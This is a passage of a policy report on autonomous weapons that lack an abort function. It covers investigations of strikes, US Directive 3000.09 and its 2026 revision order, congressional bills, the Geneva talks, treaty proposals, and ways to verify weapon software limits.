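Read literally, ICRAC's conditions would exclude the Javelin, even though its gunner has looked at the target and chosen it. That is a good reason not to require an abort function on every weapon. But an abort button isn't sufficient under any of these proposals either. The operator with three seconds would also fail ICRAC's test, for lack of time to deliberate, and would probably fail the CNAS test for lack of information.

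DiNapoli considers a universal requirement to intervene too narrow and contrary to what states already do. He suggests that people can exercise control as designers and testers, as operators and as supervisors, and that less involvement in one role requires more in another. This is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much more is required. Nobody knows, for example, how many hours of testing would make up for losing the link to a weapon over a town.

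In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the Swedish defence research agency, Eklund finds that definitions of meaningful human control share several elements, including an understanding of the weapon and its environment, the ability to intervene, and accountability. Wood describes two more abstract conditions used by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. "Tracking" means that the system responds to the moral reasons that matter to the people behind it, and "tracing" means that its behaviour leads back to at least one person who properly understood what was at stake.

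Wood objects that no weapon can track reasons. A thermostat can't either, he points out, yet its owner plainly controls it. An abort function partly answers this objection. The weapon still understands nothing, but if an operator has time to act, a reason that arises after launch, such as a woman beside the truck, can change what the weapon does.

### Refusal, error or impossibility

After a strike that nobody called off, an investigator has to find out whether the operator chose not to stop it, made a mistake or never had the chance, and each of these leaves different evidence.

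| Finding | The operator's screen | Abort commands | Datalink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | Shows a recognisable civilian with time to spare | None, or an abort followed by a new order to attack | Working in both directions |
| Error | Shows a civilian who was easy to miss, or a wrong label from the software | None, or one sent too late | Working in both directions |
| Impossibility | Shows nobody until too late, or is frozen | None, or one that arrived too late or not at all | Broken, or too slow |

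The video has to show what the operator saw, including any blurring, frozen frames and software labels. A clean copy from the camera could make an honest operator look negligent. The command log needs to record when the operator gave each order, when the weapon received it and when the weapon began to turn. Link records should cover video and commands separately, because one can fail without the other.

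Investigators also need the exact software version and settings, including any that someone changed in the field. With the same version, they could replay the video and test whether the software repeats the mistake.

Establishing whether an abort command arrived in time requires accurate clocks. In the example of the truck, the command arrives a tenth of a second after impact. If the clocks in the weapon and the ground station differ by half a second, the log could make it appear that the weapon received the command before impact and exploded anyway. The speeded-up Grdelica tape misled the public about a similar question for months.

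Even perfect technical records may not show whether an operator refused to abort or made a mistake, because both can leave a record of a visible civilian and no abort. Investigators would also need the crew's radio traffic, their orders, the number of weapons each operator was watching, and records of earlier strikes. Missing one pedestrian may be a mistake, but it is much harder to excuse an operator who waits for passengers to open their car doors, as some operators did in Kherson.

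Records of the most important seconds of an attack are the easiest to lose. If the link fails, the ground station records nothing further, and the explosion usually destroys the weapon's own log. Ukrainian officials could read the computer in the Zaporizhzhia case only because it survived and its maker hadn't encrypted it. A crash-resistant memory would help, but it would add weight and the enemy might recover secrets from it. The remaining records normally belong to the army under investigation, which can withhold or edit them. Sending a sealed copy to a military prosecutor outside the chain of command straight after each strike would at least make later changes easier to detect.

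## What limits have governments placed or proposed on weapons that cannot be called off?

No government appears to ban weapons merely because they cannot be called off. Existing rules instead limit where and how long a weapon may operate, restrict what it may attack, or require senior officials to approve it first. An early example is the 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines, which prohibited drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. It also prohibited torpedoes that stayed dangerous after missing, but did not require a way to recall either weapon.

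In 2012, the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The directive remains the fullest public example of such limits and is overdue for revision.

### What the 2023 directive requires

The current version of the directive, which the Department of Defense issued in January 2023, covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let the people who order or carry out an attack exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

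People can exercise this judgment entirely before launch. A Javelin gunner does so by choosing which vehicle to attack. A commander using a weapon like the Harpy could claim to do so by choosing the types of radar to attack, the area and the time.

The limits on time and area are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version limited only the time, and Human Rights Watch considers the added limit on area an improvement.

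This rule still doesn't require an abort function. A weapon without a datalink can comply by stopping itself, for example by self-destructing when its time runs out. The directive also sets no maximum time or area, so a search of two and a half hours would be acceptable if the commander had intended one. And the rule applies to weapons that run late or stray, so it doesn't protect a woman who steps out beside a truck just as the weapon arrives on time and in the right place.

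The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, come closest to requiring a general override. The "governable" principle requires the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. That condition isn't met when someone walks into the path of a munition diving at the truck its operator chose, because the munition is still behaving as intended.

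### When communications fail

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive, which it amended slightly in 2017, had an explicit rule about lost links. Designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms had to make sure that a weapon with degraded or lost communications would attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

The 2023 version of the US policy dropped the explicit ban on choosing new targets after a link fails. It mentions jamming and degraded communications only as possible causes of failure. People sometimes still cite the ban as current policy.

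The practical change is smaller than it looks. A munition designed to search for a new target after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it normally needs senior approval. Under the 2012 rule, senior officials could also approve a weapon that broke the rule.

The difference matters more when a weapon attacks the wrong target. If jamming cuts the link to a drone after its operator has marked a truck, the drone might lose sight of that truck and attack a similar one instead. The 2012 directive specifically required designers to prevent this. It now falls under the general duty to minimise failures, which the directive defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". That definition lets the Pentagon accept some attacks on the wrong target.

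Neither version prohibits target lock, because the drone is still attacking a target that its operator selected.

### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

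At the first review, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps the weapon within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. At the second, they check the results of realistic tests, the operators' training, and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service. Lawyers have to review the weapon at both stages.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from these senior reviews:

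- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended to work autonomously, including fire-and-forget missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against such objects, an exemption that the 2012 version did not have;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

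Under the directive, the Javelin needs no senior review because a gunner picks its target. An American equivalent of the Harpy would need one, because it attacks and does not defend anything nearby, but it would be allowed if senior officials approved it. When the directive came out, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it did not prohibit developing any particular weapon.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version of the directive did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although another part of the directive still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

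Human Rights Watch objects to the waivers and to the secrecy around the reviews. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet required a review. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so the public can't tell whether that has changed. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defence act for 2026 now requires the Pentagon to report waivers to the congressional defence committees, with the reason and the expected duration.

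The 2023 definition of an "unintended engagement" includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage as well as attacks on the wrong target. Another of the group's criticisms, that the definition leaves out unplanned harm to other people, therefore seems overstated.

Staffing may be a bigger problem than the wording, because a promise to monitor weapons does little if nobody has the job of doing it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. The auditors questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. The division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.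 The ten projects included tools as well as weapons, some were at an early stage, and the guidelines are separate from Directive 3000.09.

### A revision that has not appeared

President Donald Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to produce it and requires annual reviews after that. The memorandum aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires the AI systems the armed forces adopt to be controllable.

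The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". A strict reading could rule out AI in any weapon that nobody can watch or stop. But the Pentagon could also count a software fix after a bad strike as corrective action, so a weapon could meet the definition even if nobody could abort its attack.

Another clause requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend. The military, not the supplier, would therefore keep the power to stop a weapon. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that the memorandum also places accountability for AI within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

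Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, objected a week later in a letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. He feared that a rushed update would weaken testing and lead to the deaths of American troops, allied soldiers and civilians. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such deaths in order to get the host country to close its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego asked Hegseth to answer six questions by 26 June, including what safeguards protect civilians in host countries and whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory.

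No revision was public by early December, so there is no new wording on termination or override to compare with the 2023 text. Some of the new policy may never become public, because the memorandum provides for a classified annex.

The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. It warns that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It also cautions against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for whatever tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply any. A Pentagon official said in response that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

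This doctrine is a forecast and does not authorize any weapons. Directive 3000.09 still determines which weapons need approval. But if the people who write doctrine expect machines to start attacks, those revising the directive will probably feel pressure to make approval easier.

### Congress and the word "termination"

Some members of Congress want stricter rules in law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the 2027 defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the existing review process into law and require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms that let a person take manual control. The Pentagon would also have to record how systems selected targets and keep a central file of failures and near misses.

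These provisions come much closer to requiring an abort function than the directive does. Whether they would cover a Javelin depends on how the final law defines the systems it regulates. If it included every semi-autonomous weapon, fire-and-forget missiles could not comply, and the committee is very unlikely to intend to abolish them. A workable law would have to exempt weapons whose target a person has already chosen, or apply only to weapons that choose their own targets.

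The bill also leaves open what a weapon must do when jamming cuts its link to the operator. Unless the law specifies this, a weapon could comply by having an abort button that fails when the link is jammed.

The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, according to Liang. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would go further by extending the directive to mission planning, which would cover software that proposes target lists before anyone launches a weapon. Negotiators were still working on a final bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

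### The Geneva talks

American rules bind only American forces, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover the CIA. The Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could produce limits for many countries, but the two-year mandate the experts received in November does not specify whether their instrument will be legally binding. The United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, according to Just Security.

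The convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a rule. A binding protocol would apply only to states that joined it.

Governments also disagree about whether people must exercise "judgment" or "control". The United States has repeatedly objected to "control" in international meetings. The Pentagon removed several uses of the word from its directive in 2023 because, an official said, it had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental decision and the physical act of preventing harm.

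The choice between requiring human "judgment" and requiring human "control" could matter a great deal for a weapon that nobody can recall. A gunner exercises judgment before firing such a missile but has no physical control over it afterwards. But a requirement for "control" would not by itself mandate an abort function, since some philosophers and governments think people can control a weapon by setting tight limits before launch.

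Other Western policies also set broad standards that don't specify whether a munition needs a datalink. The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, quotes Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

### Is existing law enough?

By early 2023 more than 70 countries regarded a treaty as necessary and urgent, according to Human Rights Watch. Their reasons include the accountability problem, the danger to civilians and a moral objection to machines that choose people to kill. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calls such weapons "morally repugnant". Supporters can also argue that a treaty would be much harder to rewrite than a national policy. A US president was able to order a new version of the world's best-known national policy within 90 days.

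The United States has opposed negotiating new law and favoured voluntary commitments. Its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct won little support. Russia has also long maintained that existing law is sufficient. States that take this view argue that distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply to every weapon, and that a general ban might prohibit weapons that would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. NSPM-11 similarly says that military AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians.

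Competition is another reason for reluctance. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some American military leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

The argument from existing law is strongest for a single attack whose facts are known. A lawyer can already say, without a new treaty, that a commander should not send a weapon to search for trucks in a crowded town. Existing law is less useful to a designer deciding how long a munition may search or what it should do if its link fails, because Article 57 contains no figures and does not mention datalinks. A treaty could settle such points in advance, though any single figure would be crude because surroundings differ so much.

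A treaty also can't restrain a government that stays outside it. If Russia had refused to join, new limits would not have protected the people who died in Zaporizhzhia. Such limits might still influence which weapons other countries buy, build and export.

### What the proposals would forbid

The ICRC proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, the treaty would combine limits on targets (for example, only objects that are military by nature), on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use (for example, only where there are no civilians). People would also have to be able to supervise these weapons effectively and to intervene or deactivate them in time.

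Bode and Watts base their proposals on current practice with loitering munitions. They want states to preserve direct, real-time human assessment of each targeting decision. They would also limit the duration and area of use, keep autonomous loitering munitions out of populated areas, and adopt the Red Cross's limits on targets. They go further on software by proposing to ban machine learning and other unpredictable AI in targeting functions.

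| Rule or proposal | Javelin | Harpy in its fire-and-forget form | Target lock after the link fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Allowed without senior review | Allowed with senior approval or a waiver | Allowed if it keeps to the selected target |
| Senate committee bill | Depends on which systems the law covers | Appears not to comply, for lack of a way to intervene | Unclear |
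| ICRC | Not covered | Forbidden if timely intervention is compulsory | Not covered if a person chose the target |
| Bode and Watts | Probably allowed, since the gunner assesses the target | Forbidden, since nobody assesses the particular radar | Doubtful, especially if it uses machine learning |

The entries for the proposals apply general wording to particular weapons, so a final treaty could produce different answers. The Harpy is the hardest case for the ICRC's approach. It fits the limits on targets and predictability well, because air-defence radars are military by nature and their signals are fairly easy to recognise. It fits the supervision requirement badly, and a search lasting hours over hundreds of kilometres could break the limits on duration and area. If meeting some of the limits were enough, governments might allow a Harpy to search a small stretch of desert for 20 minutes.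 The weapon would need a datalink, like the one IAI reportedly developed for it, if every limit were compulsory.

Target lock faces looser limits because a person has chosen the object. But a drone that pursues a van through a town for 40 seconds after losing its link may be more dangerous to civilians than a Harpy circling over empty desert. The American and Red Cross rules focus on who selects the target, so they largely don't address this danger. Bode and Watts come closer to addressing it by insisting on real-time assessment, although they don't give a number of seconds.

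A limit on unsupervised flight in populated areas would address the danger directly. A 15-second limit, for example, would allow the 12-second Javelin shot described earlier and a Hornet's dive from 500 metres, which takes nine seconds at most, but would forbid the 40-second pursuit. It would also forbid long-range missiles that nobody can redirect, even against fixed military buildings, so governments would have to exempt such targets or accept a much wider ban than most of them want.

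A time limit on the search would not replace a limit on area. At 100 kilometres an hour, a munition can travel 33 kilometres in 20 minutes. If it may fly in any direction, it can reach an area of about 3,500 square kilometres. Negotiators concerned about what is near the target would need to limit the area as well.

### Checking a rule that software can break

Inspectors can count missiles, measure a fuel tank and see whether a munition has an antenna, but they can't tell from the outside what the munition will do when its link fails. Two drones that look identical might carry different software, and an operator might set a drone to break off in the morning, then reset it to search alone in the afternoon.

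A government can check its own weapons fairly thoroughly. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to look for new operating states, or modes, after a software change. It also refers to a "state transition matrix", which describes how a weapon can move between modes. For a drone with target lock, the modes might be "operator searching", "target locked", "link lost" and "searching alone". Testers would need to find out whether the drone can ever switch from "link lost" to "searching alone", directly or through other modes, and under what conditions. If an update makes this possible, the drone has gained an autonomous mode and needs a new review.

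The directive also requires regional commanders to ensure that nobody modifies a weapon in the field to operate outside the exempt categories without approval. But it requires proof that the military can reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly to correct bad behaviour, and this ability makes forbidden changes quick too. Locks on the settings and a record of every change would help, provided someone independent reads the record. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, while the Senate committee wants to give that office more to do.

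Checking another country's weapons is much harder. Inspectors could watch a demonstration in which operators select one vehicle, testers jam the link to the drone and a second vehicle appears. If the drone never attacked the second vehicle in 60 independent trials, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that it would attack less than about 5 per cent of the time under the same conditions. The trials would not cover a different mode that the owner had switched off for the visit.

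A country could also deposit a digital fingerprint of its approved software and settings with a neutral body. The fingerprint, a short code calculated from the files, would not reveal how the weapon works. After a disputed strike, investigators could calculate a fingerprint from the weapon's recovered computer and check whether it matched. They would need a computer that survived the explosion and a way to read it, and a match would prove only that the army used the declared version, not that the version was safe. Armies that release several versions a day would have to deposit a fingerprint for each one.

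Some limits are easier to build into hardware. A separate timer, not connected to the guidance software, could disarm the warhead after a fixed period that the software could not extend. An inspector could examine the timer without seeing any targeting code. A small battery would also limit how long the weapon could search, whatever the software did. Neither device would show whether a person had chosen the target, but both would physically limit how long a weapon could attack without anyone able to stop it, much as the Hague Convention required for drifting mines.
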